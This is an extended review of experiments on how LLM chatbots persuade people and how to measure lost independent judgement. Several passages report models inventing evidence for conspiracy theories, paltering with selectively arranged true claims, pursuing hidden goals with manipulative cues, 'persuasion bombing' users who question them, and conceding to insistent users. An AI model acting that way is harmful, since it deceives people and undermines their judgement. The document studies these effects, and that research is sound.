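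Plain responses moved people the most, by an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's side, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. People were also more likely to change sides after plain responses than after hedged ones, but there was no such difference between emphatic and hedged responses. The statistical models compared plain and emphatic responses only with hedged ones, not with each other, so the difference between plain and emphatic responses is less certain than the difference between either and hedged ones.

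Wu and colleagues call the plain tone "medium confidence", which may be misleading. The term describes responses that simply stated their claim, without expressing doubt or insisting. They also found that the model wrote this way by default, so the most persuasive tone in their experiment was the ordinary one, and users have no obvious reason to be wary of it.

More detailed responses also changed people's beliefs more. Detail is harder to classify than tone, because a statistic with a citation can be a good reason to believe something. The AI was always right on the factual claims, and people's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Researchers would have to compare relevant details with impressive but irrelevant ones to find out whether detail also works as a cue. The experiment used single replies and measured beliefs, so it does not show how tone affects beliefs over a conversation or whether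 it changes what people do.

Openly claiming authority may be less effective than sounding plain. In LLM conversations where people had started out disagreeing, Jones and colleagues found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion. Moore and colleagues had found the same for appeals to the persuader's own credibility. Flattery was associated with more persuasion, even when Jones and colleagues looked only at the model's opening message and adjusted for how the participant had begun. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, however, and the link with authority disappeared when they analysed all the tactics together.

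### Whether people argue back

In studies led by Geoff Tomaino, people received LLM replies labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, and they argued back less when they thought they were dealing with an AI. The replies were the same under both labels, so better arguments cannot explain the difference.

People may have argued less because they accepted more of what they read, or because they saw no point in trying to win an argument with a machine. They may also have kept thinking of objections without typing them. To measure counterarguing fully, researchers would have to ask people to list their unspoken objections, as Cacioppo and Petty did in their experiment on repeated messages.

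Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek describe the same tendency more favourably. In research published in 2025, they found that people were more open to an opposing view when it came from an AI, which they saw as less biased than a human source. A supporter of one political party may expect a supporter of the other to slant the facts, and stop listening. If an AI doesn't provoke that reaction, it can lead her to consider an option she would otherwise have ignored.

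Both findings suggest that people are less guarded with an AI, and whether this helps them depends on what the AI tells them. People can also be wrong to think an AI is impartial, as were those whose chatbots secretly promoted sponsored books.

Believing that an adviser is an AI does not always make it more persuasive. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, no one told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. About half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were no easier to persuade than the others. Participants guessed after the conversations, and how the conversations went may have influenced their guesses, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment with assigned labels would provide.

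### What happens when people check

Many people check a chatbot's answer by questioning the chatbot. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied management consultants at Boston Consulting Group who were using GPT-4 to solve a business problem. When some of them checked its facts, pointed out flaws or disagreed with its conclusions, GPT-4 often defended its answer more forcefully, with appeals to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

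When a consultant asks a chatbot for evidence to test its answer, the chatbot may give a longer defence. That defence may contain good reasons, but a chatbot can also produce one for a wrong answer. The consultant then has more arguments for the answer, but they aren't independent evidence because they all come from the source she was trying to test.

Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake, as when GPT-4o drifted towards the views of the people it was supposed to be debating. Jones and colleagues collected conversations in which LLMs openly gave up their assigned position 8.0% of the time when defending a wrong answer, but only once in 1,467 conversations when defending a right one. A concession was therefore a strong sign of an error, but holding firm was little evidence that a model was right, because models defending wrong answers also held firm 92% of the time. These models had been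 told to persuade, and the questions had definite answers. On a disputed question, a model may concede only because the user has been insistent.

The shop owner would do better to check her takings, which do not depend on what the chatbot writes. Software can also prompt people to stop and think before they accept an answer. Designers call these prompts cognitive forcing functions, after safeguards in medicine and aviation such as checklists or a rule that a doctor must name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first.

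Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these prompts with 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI, which produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, and another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it did not make the task more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises had no clear added benefit and may have been worse than doing one. The experiment measured how people judged and accepted AI-written work, so it is not direct evidence about beliefs.

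The shop owner's case suggests why asking about assumptions might work better. Suppose the chatbot gives her a plan to cut ten prices, put up a poster and write to former customers. Asking what would happen if she cut only five prices keeps her thinking about prices. If she instead asks what the plan assumes, she may notice the assumption that her prices drove customers away, and consider the other four explanations again. This mechanism is a guess, and Ghosh and colleagues did not test it in this form.

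Their participants nevertheless found the question about changing a step more helpful. In earlier research they describe, the prompts that most reduced overreliance also tended to be the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose safeguards by customer ratings could easily end up with less effective ones.

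## Does conversation with AI persuade by evidence or by weakening scrutiny?

Suppose ten minutes with a chatbot raise the shop owner's confidence in the price explanation from 30% to 60%. Several things could produce that same increase. The chatbot may have pointed out real evidence she had missed, such as a dip in her takings in the week of the price rise. It may have cited a trade survey that doesn't exist, which she weighed sensibly because she had no reason to doubt it. Or it may have made so many claims that she stopped weighing them and went along.

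Experiments rarely show whether a chatbot persuaded people by evidence or by weakening their scrutiny, because researchers vary what the chatbot writes but seldom record how people examine it. Researchers also usually count any statement that someone could look up as a "fact", even if it is false. So a finding that chatbots persuade with facts doesn't show whether people were well informed, deceived or overwhelmed.

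### The case for evidence

If chatbots persuade by supplying evidence, more evidence should persuade more, and other techniques should add little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this pattern in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. LLMs argued for one side of a political issue, and participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100.

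The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. When told simply to "Be as persuasive as you can", the models moved people by 8.3 percentage points. When told to focus on facts and evidence, they moved people by 10.6 points. Two techniques borrowed from human campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Tailoring the arguments to a person's opinions and background added less than half a point on average.

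Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the model versions in the experiments. But the researchers assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have contributed.

Conversations also persuaded more than static messages. GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further in conversation than with a 200-word text it had written, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) further. The conversations averaged seven turns and so had room for far more information than 200 words, which means the difference may not come from the back-and-forth itself.

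In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the role of evidence more directly by removing it. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against the theory. Their belief started at about 82 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
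|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Persuasive aim announced beforehand | 9.1 |
| No facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. Without facts, GPT-4 still told people the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. These conversations averaged less than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the others.

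If people were less critical because they assumed the AI was neutral, announcing its aim should have made them more careful and reduced the effect. With the announcement, the effect was a little smaller, at 9.1 points, but the experiment was likely to detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. A reduction of a quarter or a third could easily have gone unnoticed. Warnings about biased autocomplete suggestions didn't measurably protect people either, so announcements may be a poor way of making people more careful.

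The second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 people, tested whether conversation changes beliefs by wearing people down. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons for believing the theory lowered it by 11.8 points, and a chat about an unrelated subject lowered it by 1.4. After adjusting for people's initial beliefs, the researchers estimated that the single message produced 79% of the full conversation's effect. Most of the change therefore did not depend on rapport or repeated pressure.

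Costello and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people who were more willing to revise their beliefs in response to evidence changed their views more. One would expect the opposite if the conversations mainly worked on people who weren't thinking. However, participants answered the open-mindedness questions about 12 days after the conversation, and those who had changed their minds may have felt more open-minded as a result.

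People who trusted AI more also changed their views more, which suggests some deference. But the effect was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. Together, these results are strong evidence that the content of the messages accounted for most of the effect. They can't show that people judged that content well, because the evidence mostly supported the AI's position.

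### The case for weakened scrutiny

The models in the political experiments had weaker evidence, or at least used it less carefully. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an LLM that could search the web, and validated a sample of the ratings against professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

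The false claims may have been a by-product. Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Either way, people were persuaded despite the falsehoods. If they had checked the claims carefully, they should have been at least somewhat less persuaded.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran a harder test of this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false in the first three experiments, so the theories the LLM argued for were usually false. The table shows the average change in belief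 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Except in the third row, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence, and truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 and 3.84 out of 5). Making more false claims didn't obviously make a model more persuasive. Fact-checks found that 41% of Claude's claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief more.

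Arguing for the truth worked better in two respects. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. In the last experiment, people also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of a theory fell by about 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. The case for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically reliable. People may apply a stricter standard to what they say in public than to what they privately believe, but the experiment measured only what they said they would post.

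The experiments show that people in a conversation can't reliably detect false evidence, but not that the conversation made them worse at detecting it. Testing that would require a comparison with people who met the same claims in another form. Someone who reads an invented statistic about aircraft exhaust may think hard about what it implies without being able to tell that it is invented. A juror can likewise reason properly from an expert witness's lie about a blood test and reach the wrong verdict, because he has no laboratory to check it.

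### Corrections and true claims that mislead

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the second.

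This is encouraging for anyone who has to correct a false belief, but it doesn't show whether people responded to better evidence or followed whichever chatbot they had talked to last. The researchers had also told them in writing that the first AI might have used false information. The corrections came within minutes, so it isn't known whether they would work as well on a belief someone had held for a month and repeated to friends.

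Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote the theories by about two thirds but left its ability to argue against them roughly unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory at all, where belief fell by 14.4 points on average. GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points on average.

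When GPT-4o did promote a theory under the accuracy instruction, it still had 64% of its usual effect, although only about 6% of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. A model can stress facts that look suspicious, omit the context that explains them, and place true claims side by side so they seem connected.

Every statement in the shop owner's first conversation was true, so it would have complied with such an instruction. Requiring each claim to be accurate can therefore reduce deception a good deal and still allow the options people consider to narrow. The researchers did not ask people which innocent explanations they had considered, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining effect came from people no longer thinking of some options.

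### More claims than anyone can check

People can also fail to check because there is too much to check. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo returned to the idea of a compulsory exam and gave students either three or nine arguments for it. Students the exam would not affect agreed more when there were nine, whether the arguments were strong or weak, so they used the number of arguments as a cue. Among students the exam would affect, extra strong arguments increased agreement, but extra weak ones did not.

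Chatbots can produce arguments much faster than people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had three weeks' notice, paid research time and cash bonuses. The models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

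The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. With these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

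A reader who has time to check only three claims will probably miss more false ones among 37 claims than among 12. Suppose 30% of the claims are false, about the share that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 for the most persuasive combination of model and instructions. With 12 claims, she leaves 9 unchecked, of which about 3 are false. With 37, she leaves 34 unchecked, of which about 10 are false. She could distrust the whole conversation after finding one error, but about a third of the time, three checks among 37 claims would find none.

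People in the experiment showed little sign of noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

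Hackenburg and colleagues list ways that a large number of claims could persuade people without overwhelming their ability to check them. Each claim may add a little to the case, as evidence should. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Someone who cares only about a policy's cost may ignore 36 claims and change her mind because of the 37th, which is reasonable if that claim is true.

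The restriction also made messages both shorter, which gives people less to check, and slower, which gives them more time to think of objections. An experiment could separate these effects by delivering the same long messages with a 90-second pause before each. If the pause alone reduced persuasion, that would be evidence that speed had been preventing people from counterarguing. If only shortening the messages reduced it, the amount of information would be the better explanation.

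The number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness either. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made four or five after coaching. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters must have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing their claims well.

*Just the Facts* found that halving the length of GPT-4's replies didn't weaken its effect, which seems to conflict with all this. But the number of claims in those conversations fell only from about 26 to 18. If a proportional cut in claims reduces the effect by the same share in both experiments, that drop would have lowered the effect by a little over one point, far too little for the experiment to detect.

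### Manipulative cues and what they achieve

If chatbots persuaded mainly by impairing people's reasoning, one that tried to do so should persuade more. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another had the same kind of goal, but its instructions left out the cues and told it not to deceive. The control group read the slanted information cards instead.

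The experiments covered public policy, investment and health supplements. In each, the researchers counted how many people strengthened an opinion in the direction of the goal and how many crossed from the opposing side. Participants could also act. In the policy experiment, they could sign a petition or donate part of their pay; in the investment experiment, they could ask for a financial adviser or invest a bonus; and in the health experiment, they could consult a health adviser or give up pay for a trial of a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed they were real when making these choices.

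| Subject | Beliefs | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more opinions than the cards, with no reliable difference between them | Both led more people to sign a petition, but not to donate |
| Investment | Both changed more opinions than the cards, and the manipulative version strengthened more opinions than the other | Both led more people to invest a bonus, but not to ask for an adviser |
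| Health supplements | The manipulative version won over more opponents than the cards or the other version, which strengthened fewer opinions than the cards | No reliable differences |

Participants could refuse any of these offers, so the last column measures choices rather than obedience. It also shows a change of belief doesn't always lead to action. In the health experiments, the manipulative version persuaded people who had preferred the other supplement, but they were no more likely to pay for a trial.

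In an automated count of the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other version. Using them more than three times as often made no reliable difference to participants' opinions or choices on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, because the model chose when to use each cue.

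These results count against the idea that emotional pressure is the main source of a chatbot's influence, at least on policy. The investment and health results are less clear because explicit manipulation had some additional effect there. The cues also cover only some of the ways to weaken scrutiny, and both versions of the model argued for only one side.

Responses also differed reliably between at least two of the three countries on every measure in every subject, and India usually differed from both the US and the UK. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health but less likely to strengthen their opinions. Americans were more likely than people in the UK to strengthen an opinion on policy and to donate. These comparisons pooled the different conditions, so they don't show that manipulation works better in one country than another.

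### How long the effects last

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that beliefs last longer when people have thought through the arguments. How long a belief lasts could therefore be indirect evidence of whether people examined what the AI wrote.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the people who had discussed policy with an AI or a human five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be chance. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

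They note that if the AI's long, rapid messages had weakened people's critical thinking, one might expect its effect to fade faster than the humans'. Instead, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%. The argument is reasonable, but the estimate for the humans is too imprecise to support it strongly. Its 95% interval goes as high as 1.9 points, which would mean the humans kept about a quarter of their effect.

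Effects look more durable in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. At that rate of fading, almost nothing would have been left after ten months, so most of the loss probably comes early. In another experiment, effects on moral judgements lasted two weeks, which is too short to conflict with a large fall over ten months. The most durable result comes from the original experiments on arguing people out of conspiracy theories, where Costello and colleagues report no substantial fading after two months.

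The topic may explain some of this difference. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory because of a specific fact about how steel behaves in a fire may never hear a good reply to it, while someone who changes her mind about a tax will probably hear opposing arguments on the news within days. Even a well-reasoned opinion can fade as people hear new arguments or forget the old ones, so fading is weak evidence that they failed to think. There is no comparable evidence on how long AI-induced belief in false conspiracy theories would last, because the researchers corrected it before participants left.

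The effect on people's choices also faded. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, people received another £1, and neither the conversation with Claude nor the one with a fundraiser had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

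### From experiments to ordinary use

Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford who studies AI and the news, has long doubted that AI's effects outside the laboratory will match its persuasive abilities. In a 2023 article with Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, he argued that far more misleading material already exists than people want to read, so a shortage of it was never what limited its influence. Better or more personal messages still have to reach someone who will pay attention, and they then compete with everything else that person sees and already believes.

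Those arguments concerned misinformation in general and came before the large experiments on conversation, but they apply fairly well to those experiments. The policy discussions with the debaters lasted about 14 minutes, and participants were there because researchers paid them. Few people would spend that long arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. But participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two turns and still be paid, and they stayed for seven on average, so getting people to start a conversation may be harder than keeping them in it.

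Checking claims is also harder in the laboratory than at home. In DeepMind's policy experiments, participants couldn't leave the browser window, so that they wouldn't discover that the charities were invented. The experiment required this restriction, but it also kept participants from looking up the model's claims. Researchers would learn more about scrutiny from an experiment that let participants search, and recorded whether they did, than from another comparison of ratings.

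The shop owner's situation differs from these experiments in ways that could make persuasion either more or less likely. She opened the chatbot herself and wants an answer, so nobody has to win her attention. But her chatbot probably hasn't been instructed to blame her prices, unless someone has given it a hidden incentive, and it doesn't need to produce 37 claims that they are the problem.

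## How to measure a loss of independent judgement

If the shop owner's belief in the price explanation rises from 30% to 55%, the change alone doesn't show that her judgement got worse. She would give the same two ratings whether she had evidence against three of the other explanations or had stopped thinking of them and scaled up the rest to total 100%.

People can rely on a chatbot without losing independent judgement. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, contrasts rational delegation with "preference inversion". It uses that term only when a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided to a set standard, and denies or discounts the loss. The last condition seems too strict, since someone who admits the loss has still lost the ability. But the definition implies that researchers must test people without the AI. They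 must also give people some bad advice, because independent judgement includes rejecting it.

### Breadth: the options a person still has in mind

The simplest measure of breadth is to ask someone to list every explanation she considers possible, without showing her any, and count them. If the owner lists five before the conversation and two afterwards, she has lost three by this measure. But people get tired of typing or leave out what seems obvious, and a far-fetched idea counts as much as a serious one. People also recognise more options than they recall, so they may still easily recognise an explanation they didn't list. Researchers can check this by showing her the full set of explanations afterwards.

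They can also ask how much probability she leaves for explanations she hasn't named:

P(something else) = 100% − the sum of the probabilities of the named explanations

If she now gives the price rise 50% and the rival 40%, she leaves 10% for everything else, although the three explanations she no longer names started at a combined 45%. The fault-tree students also gave the catch-all category too little, with no chatbot involved, so researchers need a control group to tell whether the chatbot caused the low figure.

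Entropy combines the number of options and their probabilities in a single figure, measured in bits:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the probability of each option, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The owner's original probabilities (30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%) give an entropy of 2.23 bits. When she stops considering three of the explanations and rescales the other two to 55% and 45%, entropy falls to 0.99 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally likely options, which falls from about 4.7 to about 2.

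Entropy can also fall when no option has disappeared. If the owner gives the price rise 60% and each of the other four options 10%, entropy is 1.77 bits, though she still has all five in mind. Entropy also depends on how finely a researcher divides the options. Splitting the household budgets into rents and fuel bills, at 5% each, adds 0.1 bits without changing what she believes.

Good evidence lowers all three measures, just as forgetting does. To tell the two causes apart, researchers have to give every group the same evidence, or ask people why they dropped an option and check whether the reason is sound.

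Measuring breadth can also change it. A related measure is how often people decline to answer, since saying "I don't know" keeps their options open. In the first two film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the time. The next experiment added a confidence rating after each answer, and the rate was only 17%. The researchers suspected that the rating encouraged guessing, so they removed it from the following experiment, where people declined 32% of the time. Each experiment used different people, so these rates are only loosely comparable.

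### Scrutiny: whether people test what they read

In thought-listing, the method Cacioppo and Petty used in their study of repeated arguments, people write down whatever went through their minds as they received a message. Judges then sort the thoughts into those that support the message, those that oppose it and those that do neither. One way to score the result is

counterargument share = opposing thoughts / (supporting + opposing thoughts)

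Suppose the owner writes "twelve per cent is a lot", "two customers did complain", "March fits", "but the car park closed in April" and "must ring the bank". The note about the bank doesn't count, so her share is one in four, or 25%.

A low share of responses that show resistance may only mean that the arguments were good. Even a high share may not indicate careful thought, because rejecting the messenger can count as much as finding a flaw in the claim. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) quotes conversations from the original experiment in which a chatbot argued against people's conspiracy theories. One participant wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses," which is resistance but doesn't test any claim the chatbot made.

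A better test of scrutiny is to vary the quality of the arguments, as Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman did with the proposed university exam:

scrutiny gap = change in belief after strong arguments − change after weak arguments

Suppose strong arguments in a printed text shift people's opinions by 20 points and weak ones by 5, a gap of 15. If the same arguments from a chatbot shift them by 20 and 16, the gap is 4, and people have probably stopped telling good arguments from bad. The chatbot would have to use the same wording as the text, because an LLM might otherwise improve a weak argument.

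Researchers can also record what people check. If a chatbot cites eight sources and the owner opens two, she has checked 25% of them. Software can log this, so the measure does not depend on her memory. But she may open a page without reading it, and looking at her weekly takings once would be more useful than opening all eight links.

### Discernment: telling true claims from false ones

People may accept false claims because they can't tell them from true ones, or because they tend to answer "true" to everything. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, to separate the two. Accepting a true claim is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. The measure of discernment is

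d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

and the measure of response bias is

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. A d′ of 0 means someone cannot tell true claims from false ones, and a negative c means they lean towards answering "true".

The table shows two ways the owner's accuracy could fall by the same amount on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims.

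| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the chatbot | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Afterwards, if she accepts more of everything | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Afterwards, if she discerns less well | 72.5% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 1.20 | 0 |

In the middle row, she is almost as good as before at telling the claims apart, but she has lowered her standard for accepting them. A plain accuracy score would not show the difference.

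Scores in actual studies can be much lower. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, people who received specific tips on spotting AI-generated misinformation had a median d′ of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for those who received none. Without response bias, those scores correspond to about 58% and 55% correct answers, while guessing would give 50%.

Calculating d′ requires many test items whose truth is known, but the owner's question has no answer key. Also, d′ can't be calculated for someone who never accepts a false claim, because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers therefore replace the zero with a small number. *Associative memory advantage in grapheme-color synesthetes* used 0.01. Using 0.05 instead would lower d′ by about 0.7, so the scores of the best performers depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

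### Reliance: what people do with advice

To measure reliance, researchers usually have people answer a question, see advice and then answer again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this method to research on human advisers. If the answers are numbers, the standard measure is

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the owner starts at 30%, the chatbot suggests 70% and she ends at 50%, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it completely would give 1. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to her starting estimate. If the chatbot suggests 32% and she moves to 35%, the weight is 2.5. More importantly, the weight is the same whether the advice was right or wrong.

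Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to deal with this problem. Counting how often people agree with an AI doesn't solve it, because they may have held the same view already. Nor do ratings of trust, since someone can greatly trust a system that merely agrees with her. More informative measures use only the cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer and one of them was right:

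relative self-reliance = people who were first right and kept their answer after wrong advice / all people who were first right and got wrong advice

relative AI reliance = people who were first wrong and switched after right advice / all people who were first wrong and got right advice

Suppose 40 shop owners answer correctly at first and then get wrong advice, and 26 of them keep their answer. Their relative self-reliance is 65%. Another 60 answer incorrectly at first and then get correct advice, and 45 of them switch to the correct answer, so their relative AI reliance is 75%.

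Relative self-reliance most closely measures the ability to reject bad advice, but on its own it rewards stubbornness. An owner who never changed her mind would score 100% on it and 0% on relative AI reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. For these owners, the ratio is 75% divided by 35%, or about 2.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that they followed right and wrong advice equally often. The ratio becomes very large when hardly anyone follows wrong advice, so the separate rates should be reported as well.

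These measures require people to answer before they see any advice, and Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments did not collect such answers. But giving a first answer may make people more resistant to advice, because they have committed themselves. The measures also don't fit the many people who open a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer and 20 tested novices. Measuring a loss of judgement requires tracking a change over time, but the review found little research on how reliance develops.

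### Four weeks of help with misinformation

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people across three sessions, two weeks apart, in which they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated. In each session, participants first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and argued for the right answer. Finally, they judged new items without help.

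The researchers recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, with AI and before it (average of all sessions) | +21.3 points |
| New items straight after using AI, week 4 and week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of a session, week 4 and week 0 | −6.8 points (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7) |

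According to the abstract, the fall of 15.3 points suggests that AI may harm people's long-term ability to detect misinformation. Performance at the start of a session is a better test of this, because people had spent two weeks away from the study's chatbot, but the fall there could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the steeper fall straight after using AI may come from short-term dependence or fatigue.

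The study also had no control group that did the same tasks without AI. The researchers compared people with themselves, which removes stable differences between individuals, but could not rule out boredom or a general decline over the sessions. In weeks 2 and 4, the last part of the session also included two extra items. The researchers left these out of the analysis, but participants still had to judge them.

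Accuracy on the fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on the real ones barely changed. The paper reports accuracy and not d′, so the starting percentages in this example are invented. If people at first accepted 70% of the real items and 30% of the fake ones, and after four weeks accepted 70% and 56%, d′ would fall from 1.05 to 0.37 and c would fall from 0 to −0.34. They would have become worse at telling the items apart and more inclined to answer "real".

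The study also could not test whether people rejected bad advice. The researchers had removed the 6 of 55 items that the AI classified wrongly, so the AI was meant to argue only for correct answers.

Experiments on schoolwork have included the missing control group. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) describes one in which high-school students with access to GPT-4 solved more problems than a control group, but did worse than the control group once they lost access. This is better evidence that AI help can weaken a skill, although the skill was problem-solving rather than judging an adviser's claims.

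### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

Another approach is to check whether AI moves opinions in the same direction as a process that most people would accept as a good way to change one's mind. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, as the comparison. In these polls, a random sample of citizens rate policy proposals, read balanced briefing material, discuss the proposals in small groups and question competing experts, then rate the proposals again.

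The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans rate some of these proposals from 0 to 10, talk to one of six LLMs, and then rate the same proposals again. The LLMs were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. About three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and a control group talked about travel.

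Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the AI conversations. The correlation was statistically reliable for both the general policy questions and the questions about chatbots. The control group showed no reliable correlation, but it was only a third as large as the other group, so its averages were noisier and a real correlation would have been harder to detect.

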